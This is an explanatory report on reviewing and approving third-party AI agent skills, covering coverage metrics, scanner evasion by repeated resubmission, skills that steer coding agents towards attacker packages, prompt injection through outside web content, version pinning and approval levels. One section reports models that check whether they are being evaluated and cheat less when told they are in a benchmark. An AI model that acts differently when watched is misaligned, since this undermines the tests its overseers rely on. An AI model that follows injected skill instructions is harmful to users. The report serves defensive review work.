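An operator can at least find out which parts of a skill the tests never covered. *Skill Coverage* (Tan, Huang and Sun, 2026) rewrites each testable instruction in a skill as a condition and an expected behaviour. In one example, the condition is that the agent adds calculated values to a spreadsheet, and the expected behaviour is that it uses Excel formulas. A run covers this instruction only if the agent adds a calculated value, and the agent then passes or fails depending on whether it used formulas.

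In runs from SkillsBench, a benchmark of how much skills help agents, average coverage ranged from 39% to 46% of the instructions across five combinations of agent and model. A language model judged whether each instruction was covered, and it agreed with people in 89% of a sample. SkillsBench tests usefulness, so a security review with targeted tasks might cover more. Still, an agent can evidently complete its task while leaving more than half of a skill's instructions untried.

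Alibaba Cloud checks coverage before it runs the tests. Si, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Production Cloud Skills Adequately Tested?*, describe how three agents separately list the operations that a skill prescribes. People settle the final list, then correct a model's proposals about which planned tests would exercise each operation. The list keeps an operation that only one agent noticed, provided that the reviewers agree it belongs there. The score is the share of operations that at least one test would exercise:

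coverage = operations exercised by at least one test / all operations on the list.

A test counts as covering an operation only if every run that correctly followed the skill would reach that operation. For example, if a test of a skill that deploys a web application begins with a suitable network already in place, it never exercises the steps that create one. If the deployment succeeds, the test also never exercises the clean-up after a failure.

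The company requires a score of at least 80% and recommends at least 90%. At the first assessment, 57 of 157 skills scored below 80%, and 76 scored below 90%. These were a large cloud company's own skills being prepared for release, so professionally developed skills can also have gaps of this size.

High coverage doesn't make a skill safe. Si and colleagues point out that the agent may carry out a covered operation with the wrong settings, or the test's check may be too weak to catch the error. Both methods also take their list from what the skill prescribes, and an attacker will not document the trigger. For scripts, an operator can add ordinary code coverage, which records the lines that ran, and pass the lines that never ran to a static reviewer. This would at least flag a block of code that runs only in January.

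Targeted tests also help, but Lan and Xiao accept that a skill may look safe on the tasks RSA generates and still misbehave because of untested inputs, outside conditions or long interactions.

### Differences between the test and real use

A user may run the skill with a different model from the one in the test. *Trust Me, Import This* (Liu, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) studied malicious skills that steer coding agents towards a software package of the attacker's choice. For one target package, the steering worked on 24% of requests with Phi-4-mini and on 100% with two larger models. Phi-4-mini also remained less susceptible to skills tuned on other models. A host who tested on Phi-4-mini could therefore seriously underestimate how often the same skill would succeed with a more susceptible model. The study tested only five small open-weight models, so the percentages may not apply to current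 commercial agents.

A review that enables only one skill, as RSA does, will miss any harm that requires two skills loaded together. A registry can't test every combination, because ClawHub's 68,096 listings in July made about 2.3 billion pairs. For a user with 20 skills installed, a new skill adds only 20 pairs, so the user's host is in a better position to run this test than the registry.

Real accounts differ from decoys in what they contain and what they allow. A test mailbox may hold five messages and no contacts, while a real one holds years of correspondence, some of it from strangers, and can be used to reset the passwords of other accounts. A host can narrow the gap by opening a real account only for testing and giving it the same permissions as a user's account. This costs more than a simulated service and requires care, because a malicious skill could send real messages from the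 account.

Long sessions are harder to imitate. By the time a user invokes the invoice skill, the agent may have been working for hours, and earlier instructions and stored memories may affect what it does. Some attacks appear only after more than one session, so a review could include one test late in a long session and another in a new session that keeps the old memory. Even so, the skill may change after the host approves it.

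### Agents that suspect a test

The execution agent might also behave differently because it recognises a test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In 96% of runs of one AISI pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to an article about the findings by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

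A model that suspects it is being tested won't necessarily act on that suspicion, but *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gives some tentative evidence that it may. In an environment built to tempt the model into cheating, Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. The same line barely affected the previous version, which went from 57% to 53%. Most sandboxes would give a much weaker cue than an outright statement that something is a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema complains that Anthropic has given little or no estimate of how much such awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour.

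None of this work measured skill reviews. An agent that became more cautious in a test might refuse a harmful step that it would carry out for a user, which would make the skill look safer than it is. The size of any such effect is unknown. Making the test more realistic probably helps. AISI found that models considered whether they were being tested substantially less often in a set-up that imitated a coding agent at work inside an AI company than in a standard testing framework. A more realistic test of the invoice skill would put the decoy password file in a folder with the clutter of a normal computer, instead of beside only ten invoices.

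### Harm that looks like ordinary work

Sometimes a reviewer can't recognise a harmful act in the trace because the skill is allowed to take that kind of action and only the purpose or destination is wrong. For example, recommending software packages is part of a coding skill's job, whoever benefits from the choice. In Liu, Hsu and colleagues' study, the static scanners missed the five malicious skills or rated them low-risk, only one of four AI-based auditors caught them, and a commercial sandbox service flagged all five. The comparison covered only malicious skills, so it doesn't show how many honest coding skills the tools that caught them would also have flagged.

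Legitimate skills can look just as suspicious. *The sorry state of skill distribution*, which the security company Trail of Bits published in June 2026, describes a script in Anthropic's official skills for Word, Excel and PowerPoint files. The script loads extra code into the office program LibreOffice to get around a restriction in some sandboxes. Trail of Bits found it hard to imagine a skill doing anything more suspicious. Cisco's scanner, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, rated the problem low based on the explanation inside the skill, while one of the scanner's fixed rules rated it medium.

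A reviewer has to accept such explanations to approve Anthropic's skill, but then it will accept them from attackers too. Reading the skill more carefully can't fully solve this, because the honest and dishonest versions could contain the same words. Information from outside the skill can help, such as who published it and whether the user's computer has the restriction the script is supposed to get around.

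Naming approved destinations in the contract, instead of allowing all network access, also helps. For a coding skill, the host could list approved packages, or run the same tasks with and without the skill and compare the packages the agent chooses. A package that appears only with the skill deserves a closer look, even if the skill is allowed to recommend packages.

Some harm happens on systems the monitor can't observe. Suppose the host lets the invoice skill send each scan to an online service that extracts the text. The network log will be the same whether the company running the service deletes the scans afterwards or sells them. The host can forbid the upload or decide to trust the company, but no test of the skill can show what the company does with the scans.

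### Harm the contract leaves out

A reviewer that checks a run clause by clause can miss damage that no clause covers, often caused by a skill whose author meant no harm. Si and colleagues write that wrong guidance in a cloud skill can lead an agent to unsafe configuration, unnecessary cost, incomplete recovery after a failure, and changes to the wrong resource. A carelessly written skill could cause an agent to leave an expensive server running all month without touching a password or contacting an unapproved address.

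The invoice contract has a gap like this. Suppose a supplier sends an invoice and then a corrected copy with the same date and number. The skill gives both files the same name, and on many systems the second would silently replace the first. Clause 2 lets the skill rename files but not change their contents, and people could disagree about whether replacing a file breaks that rule. None of the five evaluation actions includes two invoices with the same date and number, so the evaluation would miss the problem. Once somebody notices the gap, it is easy to fix by adding a clause that requires the folder to hold the same number of files before and after, and a test with two such invoices.

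Someone who forgets a danger while writing the contract will probably forget it again while choosing the tests, so it makes sense for the reviewer to also list every lasting effect in the trace that no clause explains. A program can produce most of that list by comparing files, settings and accounts before and after the run. A person then decides whether each unexplained effect matters, and adds a clause if it does. This would catch the server left running, and also the missing invoice if a test happened to include a duplicate. The host can also have standing rules against deleting data, spending money or changing access rights without approval, whatever the skill is for.

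Security flaws in non-malicious skills are harder to see in a trace. ClawHub had 315 skills in which agent input could trigger arbitrary commands, and a skill like these works correctly when tested with ordinary input. The harm occurs only if an outsider later supplies hostile input, so the review has to supply some itself or have a static reviewer look for the flaw in the code. A contract that covers only the skill's behaviour on ordinary input would not require either step.

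### Authors who revise a skill until it passes

All these gaps matter more if an attacker can keep submitting new versions. Suppose a reviewer catches each malicious version with probability *d*, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *k* versions gets through is 1 − *d*^*k*. With RSA's measured detection rate of 88%, the attacker would succeed 47% of the time with five versions and 92% of the time with 20. Even at 98.4%, the rate for Sentry's scanner on MalSkillBench, the attacker would have a 50% chance with 43 versions.

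Real attempts aren't independent. Several versions may share the feature that the scanner detects, which makes the attacker's job harder than the formula suggests. But an attacker who can read the scanner's explanations learns what to change, which makes it easier. The mutation test on RSA doesn't show which effect is larger, because the attacker in that test never saw RSA's verdicts.

Trail of Bits got malicious skills past ClawHub's scanners, Cisco's scanner and all three scanners on the skills.sh marketplace, and concluded that no amount of scanning can reliably detect malicious skills.

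A host can make it harder for attackers to rehearse against its review by keeping its tests private, changing them between reviews and limiting how often an author may resubmit. A registry can also compare each new submission with versions it has rejected, since a series of small changes to the same suspicious step is useful evidence. Honest authors need to know why a skill failed, but explaining the failure also helps attackers. None of these measures stops an attacker from downloading an open-source scanner and practising on that, so private tests should not simply repeat what a public scanner does.

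### Whether scanning is worth relying on

Trail of Bits argues that the problems with scanners are structural. An attacker can make unlimited attempts to get past a fixed scanner. A skill can mix code, data and ordinary language in any combination. The cost of running models is an incentive to scan with weaker ones and to skip parts of long files. An instruction that is harmless in one environment can be harmful in another, so there may be no correct verdict on the files alone. The company advises against using public marketplaces for agents in sensitive settings, and prefers small collections that someone has chosen and takes responsibility for.

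A skilled attacker might get past a review, but many attackers don't make the effort. Most of the real malicious skills in *MalSkillBench* were variations on one attack, and VirusTotal caught nearly all of those. Careless authors don't try to hide their mistakes either. A review that stops both groups still prevents real harm.

Review can also make a successful attack less effective. When Liu, Hsu and colleagues revised a skill in response to the detectors' reports, one AI auditor stopped flagging it and the sandbox service lowered its verdict from "malicious" to "suspicious". But the revised skill steered the agent on only 66% of requests, down from 90%. These percentages fit 19 and 26 successes out of 29 requests, with one model and one target package, so this is thin evidence of a general trade-off. A host that held back every "suspicious" skill would still have stopped the revised one.

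How much work a review adds for an attacker also matters. Trail of Bits needed less than an hour to devise and build three of its four test skills, and a few hours for the fourth. A criminal does that work once and can then offer the skill to thousands of people, so a few hours' work will deter only those who weren't very committed. To discourage a serious attacker, a review would have to add much more work, or add it again for every new victim.

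The disagreement is smaller than Trail of Bits' conclusion suggests. The company accepts that better scanners help a little, and it contributed improvements to Cisco's. It tested public scanners that mainly read files, so its results don't measure the effectiveness of a private review that runs the skill against the host's own contract. Attackers would find it harder to practise against such a review, though nobody has yet tested one against an attacker who could try repeatedly. On present evidence, it is reasonable to rely on a review to remove crude attacks and obvious mistakes, but a pass isn't enough reason to give a stranger's skill access to anything whose loss would seriously harm the user. The curated collections that Trail of Bits prefers also need reviews, since somebody has to decide which skills to include.

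## Deciding whether to enable a skill, and reviewing it again

After a review, the host can block the skill, enable it with a warning, enable it with fewer permissions than it requests, or enable it as is. If reliable records show that the skill broke an absolute prohibition in the contract, the host should block it. In most other cases the host has only a probability on which to base its decision, and the best choice depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

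### How the cost of a mistake sets the threshold

Suppose that, after the review, the host thinks the skill is malicious with probability *p*. Enabling a malicious skill would cost *L* on average. Blocking a harmless one would cost *C*, which is mostly the time it takes to find or write a replacement. The expected cost is *pL* for enabling the skill and (1 − *p*)*C* for blocking it, so blocking is cheaper when

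*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

If an attack would do 100 times as much harm as a wrongful block, the threshold is about 1%. In the earlier example, where 1% of the registry's skills were malicious, a skill flagged by a review with RSA's rates had a 10% chance of being malicious, and a skill that passed had a 0.13% chance. A host with a 1% threshold would block the flagged skill and enable the other. For an agent that can reach a company's payroll, an attack might do 1,000 times as much harm as a wrongful block. The threshold then drops to 0.1%, and even the skill that passed is too risky to enable in full. Someone with an empty spare laptop might consider an attack only five times as harmful as a wrongful block, which gives a threshold of 17%, so even the flagged skill could be worth trying.

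Reducing the skill's permissions lowers *L*. Suppose a malicious invoice skill could do $10,000 of damage with full access, but only $500 if the agent could access only the invoice folder and couldn't reach outside addresses. Wrongly blocking the skill costs $20. The restrictions occasionally interfere with a harmless skill, at an average cost of $2.

| Chance that the skill is malicious | Expected cost of enabling in full | Expected cost with fewer permissions | Expected cost of blocking |
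|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13% (passed the review) | $13 | $3 | $20 |
| 1% (not reviewed) | $100 | $7 | $20 |
| 10% (flagged) | $1,000 | $52 | $18 |

With these invented figures, restricting the skill has the lowest expected loss until the chance of malice reaches about 3.5%, when blocking becomes the better choice. The host can only guess at the chance of malice, but a rough guess is enough, because restricting would still be best if the true chance for a skill that passed were five times as high. Restrictions do more harm when they remove access the skill needs, such as an email skill's ability to send email.

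Restrictions also limit damage from honest mistakes. *OWASP Agentic Skills Top 10 explained* is a guide by the security company Adversa AI to a list of risks from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP). The company catalogued nine publicly documented incidents with AI coding agents between June 2025 and July 2026. Legitimate tools with too much authority caused all nine, and none involved a malicious skill. Malicious skills have mostly affected general-purpose agents such as OpenClaw.

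A warning leaves the decision to the user, which makes sense if the user knows something the reviewer doesn't, such as who wrote the skill. It works badly if warnings are common. If a registry warned about every skill that ClawHub's model-based judge labels suspicious, 38% of listings would carry a warning. Adversa AI measured several scanners and found that they flagged between 9% and 62% of legitimate skills. It predicts that when such a scanner blocks developers' work, they will make it advisory, then ignore it, then delete it. Unit 42 found that most mismatches between declarations and behaviour come from sloppy documentation, so a host that blocked every mismatch would mainly penalise authors for poor documentation. A warning that describes a specific event, such as an attempt to open a password file, gives the user more to act on than a general statement that the skill may be risky.

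### How Anthropic scans skills and plugins

Anthropic runs a service of this kind for organisations on its Enterprise plans. According to Anthropic's *Get started with skill and plugin scanning*, Claude reviews a third-party skill or plugin (a package that can contain several skills) whenever a member uploads or edits one. The review runs in an environment isolated from the organisation's normal Claude sessions and usually takes one or two minutes. Anthropic then deletes the scanned copy and keeps only the result and basic metadata.

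| Result | Meaning | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Claude found nothing concerning | The skill installs normally |
| Warn | Claude couldn't fully verify the skill | Members can use it after acknowledging a caution banner |
| Fail | Claude detected malicious content | Nobody can use it unless somebody with authority allows it |

Owners and members whose role lets them manage the organisation's libraries can override a fail or a warning, but ordinary members can't, even for skills they uploaded. Anthropic is introducing the override gradually. It applies to a single version of a skill, and Claude scans each new version. Overriding also removes the banner for everyone with access to the skill, so they no longer see that Claude flagged the skill.

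Anthropic stores each result and reuses it when someone uploads the same skill unchanged. This saves time and prevents a member from resubmitting a blocked skill until the model happens to pass it. Resubmitting could otherwise work because a model-based reviewer can change its verdict, as SkillSpector did for more than half of the skills in one repeated test. But a mistaken pass can last as long as the stored result.

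Since 2 October 2026, scanning has been on by default for Enterprise organisations that hadn't already chosen a setting. It leaves out:

- skills and plugins that were in the organisation before scanning began;
- skills that members create with Claude;
- MCP servers, which give agents extra tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol, and any skills shared through them;
- organisations that manage their own encryption keys, have Anthropic retain no data, or use a configuration for US health-privacy rules.

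Anthropic's *Skills for enterprise* adds that the service doesn't scan skills uploaded through the Claude API, the interface that developers use to build Claude into their own software. An organisation could therefore scan every skill its office staff upload while its own products run unscanned skills. The older skills are easier to deal with. An edit triggers a scan, so an administrator could probably get a result for each one by editing it or uploading it again.

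Anthropic describes a review of the skill's contents and doesn't mention running the skill. On that description, it is a static review by a separate model, with no contract from the host. It checks for skills built to misuse their access, and Anthropic acknowledges that it won't catch a skill that behaves in unintended ways without being malicious. The invoice skill that overwrites one of two invoices with the same name would pass, which is correct by the scan's standard. Anthropic's guides don't give a detection rate or a false positive rate, so an organisation can't work out how likely a skill that passed is to be malicious.

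None of the three results restricts what the skill can do. A host that wants to enable a skill with fewer permissions has to set those permissions separately.

### Anthropic's manual checklist

Anthropic tells organisations to use scanning alongside a manual review, not in place of one. Anthropic sets out eight steps:

1. Read every file in the skill's folder.
2. Run the scripts in a sandbox and check that their output fits the skill's description.
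3. Look for instructions to ignore safety rules, hide actions from the user or behave differently for particular inputs.
4. Search the scripts and instructions for network access.
5. Check that no file contains a password or key.
6. List the commands and tools that the skill tells Claude to use, and consider the combined risk if it both reads files and uses the network.
7. Confirm that outside addresses lead where they should.
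8. Look for any route by which sensitive data could leave, including Claude's replies to the user.

The second step is a partial dynamic review. It would probably expose the PowerPoint skill's backup script if somebody was watching the network, since the script could upload the presentation while printing normal-looking output. But running a script by itself doesn't show what an agent will do after reading the instructions. The malicious email skill from Liu and colleagues' study needed no malicious script, so a reviewer who ran only its scripts would find nothing. A careful reader should catch it in the third step, when they read the file.

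The checklist also takes a person's time for every skill and every update. Anthropic's table of risk indicators can help a host decide which ones need the most time. It rates scripts, network access, stored credentials, references to MCP tools and attempts to manipulate the agent's instructions as high concerns. Access to files outside the skill's folder is a medium concern.

Anthropic recommends that a skill's author supply three to five test queries. The organisation should try them on every model it uses, running the skill both alone and alongside the skills already installed, because a new skill with a broad description may take over requests meant for another. These tests mostly measure whether the skill is useful. For security, Anthropic's rule that authors should not review their own skills is more important. If the author is a stranger, the organisation should write the test queries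 as well as review the skill.

### How OWASP's guidance compares

OWASP published version 1.0 of its Agentic Skills Top 10 on 17 August 2026. The risks range from deliberately malicious skills to organisations that keep no record of what their staff have installed. *Top 10 Agentic Skills Risks from OWASP* (Ankerholz, 2026) lists all ten.

The June draft of OWASP's *Agentic Skills Top 10* (2026) supports the central idea of a contract-based review. It recommends running skills in a sandbox and comparing what they do with what they declare. It gives this advice under three risks: excessive permissions, misleading metadata and poor scanning. For misleading metadata, it recommends doing the test before a registry publishes the skill.

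But OWASP's comparison starts from the developer's declaration, which the same draft describes as strings the attacker controls. The host therefore still needs its own prohibitions. OWASP's proposed format for skills would make the declarations more useful, because it lists the domains a skill may contact instead of only whether it may use the network. It would also stop a skill from writing to the agent's memory unless the user explicitly agrees.

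OWASP and Anthropic differ on incomplete reviews. According to Adversa AI, which helped review version 1.0, OWASP wants scanners to report "incomplete" as a separate result from "pass" and "fail", and to call a skill clean only if the scan covered everything it was meant to. Anthropic blocks a skill until its scan finishes, but if Claude couldn't fully verify the skill by then, the result is a warning and members can use it. If the skill comes from a stranger, it seems safer to withhold access until somebody has looked at it.

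Adversa AI also argues that a scanner's output should only be advice, and makes scanning the eighth of its nine steps, after listing the installed skills, isolating the agent and limiting its credentials. The false alarm rates it measured support that order. Anthropic's automatic block is easier to defend than one with no appeal, because an owner can lift the block after reading the reason for it.

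### How an approved skill can change

A review covers the skill as it was on the day of the review, but the user runs it later. Constantin (2026), in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*, reported in June that the security company AIR got a harmless test skill through the scanners it tried, then changed the outside content that the skill pointed to. AIR says it reached about 26,000 agents. Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, cautions that AIR sells security products.

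Version 1.0 of OWASP's list includes untrusted external instructions as a separate risk, in the position where the June draft had unsafe loading of skill files. An agent that reads a web page as part of a skill may follow any instructions on that page. The author can rewrite the page at any time without changing the skill.

The skill's own files can change too. Its author may publish a new version, or an attacker may take over the author's account and publish one. Some agents install updates automatically, and OpenClaw can load a changed skill in the middle of a session. A skill may also depend on other people's software packages, which are updated separately.

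### Keeping the reviewed version

The simplest protection is to specify an exact version of each skill in production, as Anthropic advises. Otherwise, API requests use the latest version, so anyone in the workspace who uploads a new one immediately changes what the organisation's agents run. Anthropic also recommends keeping the previous version available in case the new one causes problems.

A version number is only a label, so the host should also record a checksum, a short code computed from the contents of the files. Any change to the files produces a different checksum. The host computes one checksum when the review ends and compares it with another computed from the exact files the agent is about to load. In September 2026, researchers disclosed that four major coding agents had loaded plugin code without verifying that it matched the fixed version (Trent, 2026, *When Your AI Coding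 Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*). OWASP recommends the same check for every software package the skill depends on.

Neither measure covers a web page that the skill tells the agent to read. The software security company Mend.io notes in *The skill layer is a dependency problem without a lockfile* (2026) that package managers can record the exact version of every software component, but nothing equivalent exists for outside instructions. Mend.io and Adversa AI both suggest that the host could either store a copy of the page with the skill or record the page's checksum and verify it each time the agent loads the page. Adversa AI adds that a missing page or a redirect to an unreviewed one should count as a failure.

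Suppose the invoice skill has the agent read the latest naming rules on its author's website. The host could save a copy of the rules as they stood during the review, point SKILL.md to that copy, and block the website. The skill would miss any later improvements to the rules, which is a small loss for invoice names.

This doesn't work for a skill whose purpose is to read changing content, such as news or prices. A list of approved websites limits where the agent can go and where it can send data, but the text on an approved site can still change. For these skills, the host has to assume that the agent will sometimes read hostile instructions, and should keep passwords and other valuable data out of the agent's reach.

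Pinning a skill to one version also delays security patches. OWASP's entry on updates covers both users who never install a fix and agents that automatically install a malicious update. An attacker can describe a malicious release as an urgent patch, so the host shouldn't skip the review even when the release notes mention security. If the old version has a serious flaw, the host can switch the skill off until the new version has been reviewed.

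### When to repeat the review

Anthropic tells organisations to treat every update as a new deployment that needs a full security review. Checking only the changed lines can miss an attack split across versions, where one version adds a harmless-looking script and the next adds the instruction to run it. Reading the changes first still helps reviewers decide what new evaluation actions should target.

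A skill may need another review when the model changes, even if its files stay the same. Adversa AI notes that resistance to prompt injection is a property of the model, not the skill, so a skill that was safe enough with one model may be exploitable with a weaker one. The host should record which model ran the tests and which judged them, because the follow-up work depends on which one changed.

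| What changed | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| The skill's files or the packages it depends on | The whole review |
| Outside content that the skill reads | A review of the new content, and the tests that use it |
| The execution agent or its model | The test runs and their verdicts |
| The reviewer model | Its test on known skills, then its verdicts on the stored traces |
| The contract | Verdicts on the stored traces, with new runs for any clause they don't cover |
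| The other skills installed | Tests that load the skills together |

If the host keeps the traces, it can repeat some of the review without running the skill again. For example, if the host adds a rule against leaving temporary files behind, a program can check the old file logs. A new reviewer model can also judge the old traces in a fresh conversation, and a person can look at any verdict that changes.

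Installed skills should sometimes be reviewed even when nothing has changed. OWASP recommends rescanning them as scanners improve, and Anthropic advises rerunning tests periodically, but neither gives an interval. It seems sensible to base the interval on what the skill can access, reviewing a skill often if it can send email from a real account and rarely if it only formats text offline.

A host that finds a problem with a skill needs a record of where it is installed. OWASP's draft recommends an inventory with each skill's name, version, checksum, installation date, installer and latest scan result, along with a procedure for withdrawing skills. A malicious skill can leave instructions in the agent's memory or identity files that remain after the skill is uninstalled, so the host should check those files and replace any passwords the skill could have read.

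### Tying human approval to the strength of the evidence

A host can also enable a skill but require a person to approve certain actions. Metere (2026), in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, argues that asking for approval of every action fails because busy people start approving requests without reading them. Metere proposes asking only about irreversible actions, and asking less often as the evidence about the skill gets stronger. Irreversible actions include sending an email or a payment, but not changing a file if the agent's software holds the change in a buffer and can undo it.

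Each skill has one of four verification levels.

| Level | Evidence | Irreversible actions that need approval |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified | None | All of them |
| Declared | A trusted person or service has examined the skill and signed a statement that it stays within its declared capabilities | Those outside the declared capabilities |
| Tested | The skill has also passed a test with agents that push for destructive actions | The same, but the session ends if the log doesn't match what happened |
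| Formal | A program can check a proof that the skill stays within its declared capabilities | The same as for a tested skill |

Every third-party skill starts as unverified, even if it has a valid signature, because a signature shows who endorsed the files, not how they behave. Only signers authorised by the host can raise a skill's verification level, and they must do so before a session begins. The tested level applies only to the exact files that passed, so changing the skill cancels it. The agent can't edit a skill during a session without approval, and any edited version needs verification before the next session.

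The rules for undeclared actions need clarifying. In Metere's description of the levels, these actions go through the approval process, but in the description of capabilities, the software refuses them outright. Refusal is the safer reading for a stranger's skill.

To reach the tested level, a skill has to satisfy the condition

*D* = *S*,

where *D* is the collection of changes that actually happened during the run, and *S* is the collection of actions that the log lists as approved and completed. The comparison covers the type of action and its target. If the log lists nine renamed invoices and the folder contains ten, something got around the approval process. The same comparison catches false log entries, actions that silently failed, and actions that affected the wrong file.

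Metere acknowledges that the condition misses harmful content written to an approved target. A skill with permission to update a list of suppliers could replace one supplier's bank details with an attacker's, and *D* would still equal *S*. The condition also misses data that leaves through a channel the log doesn't cover. It mainly tests whether the approval system works, so a malicious skill could still reach the tested level. A host that used these levels for third-party skills should also require a pass against its own contract.

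Metere's experiments have the same limitation. In 27,000 simulated runs, the check caught every inserted fault and raised no false alarms. But the faults were the four kinds that the condition catches by definition, so the result mainly confirms that the program works. In a second experiment, ten families of language models produced 9,724 harmful and legitimate requests. The basic system stopped 76.3% of the harmful ones with no false alarms. Metere says the misses were requests in which the model had failed to produce a real attack. Neither experiment measured whether the levels distinguish malicious skills from harmless ones, or whether people read approval requests more carefully when they see fewer.

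The principle is still useful without the rest of the system. A host could let the invoice skill rename files without asking, because the agent's software can keep the old names and restore them. If a later version could also email a summary to the accounts department, the host could require approval for each email until the new version had been reviewed.

### What a formal proof could add

When Metere first proposed the levels, nobody had a method for reaching the highest one. Eight days later, *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) proposed a method that aims to prove that every capability used or requested in a session is one the skill declared.

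The proof treats scripts and the language model differently. A script is an ordinary program, so an analyser can work out, without running it, the widest set of effects it could have, whatever its input. If that set is within the declared capabilities, anything the script does will be too. No comparable analysis exists for the model, so Metere assumes that the model might attempt anything and puts a checkpoint between it and the outside world that rejects any tool call beyond the declared capabilities.

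A third method searches for sequences of tool calls that would break the rule that the log must match what happened. With *n* declared capabilities, there are (*n* + 1)^*k* possible sequences of *k* calls, where the extra 1 stands for any undeclared call. For ten capabilities and eight calls, that is about 214 million, few enough for a computer to check them all. The results go into a signed package that the host's software can check without relying on whoever produced the proof.

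Such a proof could rule out some harm that testing misses, such as the upload that begins in January, because a sound analysis covers every branch of the script. If the skill hasn't declared network access, the proof will fail.

Many harmless scripts would probably fail. When an analyser can't determine what a script might do, for instance because the script builds a command while running, it has to assume the script could do anything. Metere demonstrates the method on a sample skill, which doesn't show how many published skills could pass.

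Even a valid proof can't establish that the invoice skill names files correctly or that the agent's closing message is true. It also doesn't protect against an attacker who openly declares the network access the attack needs.
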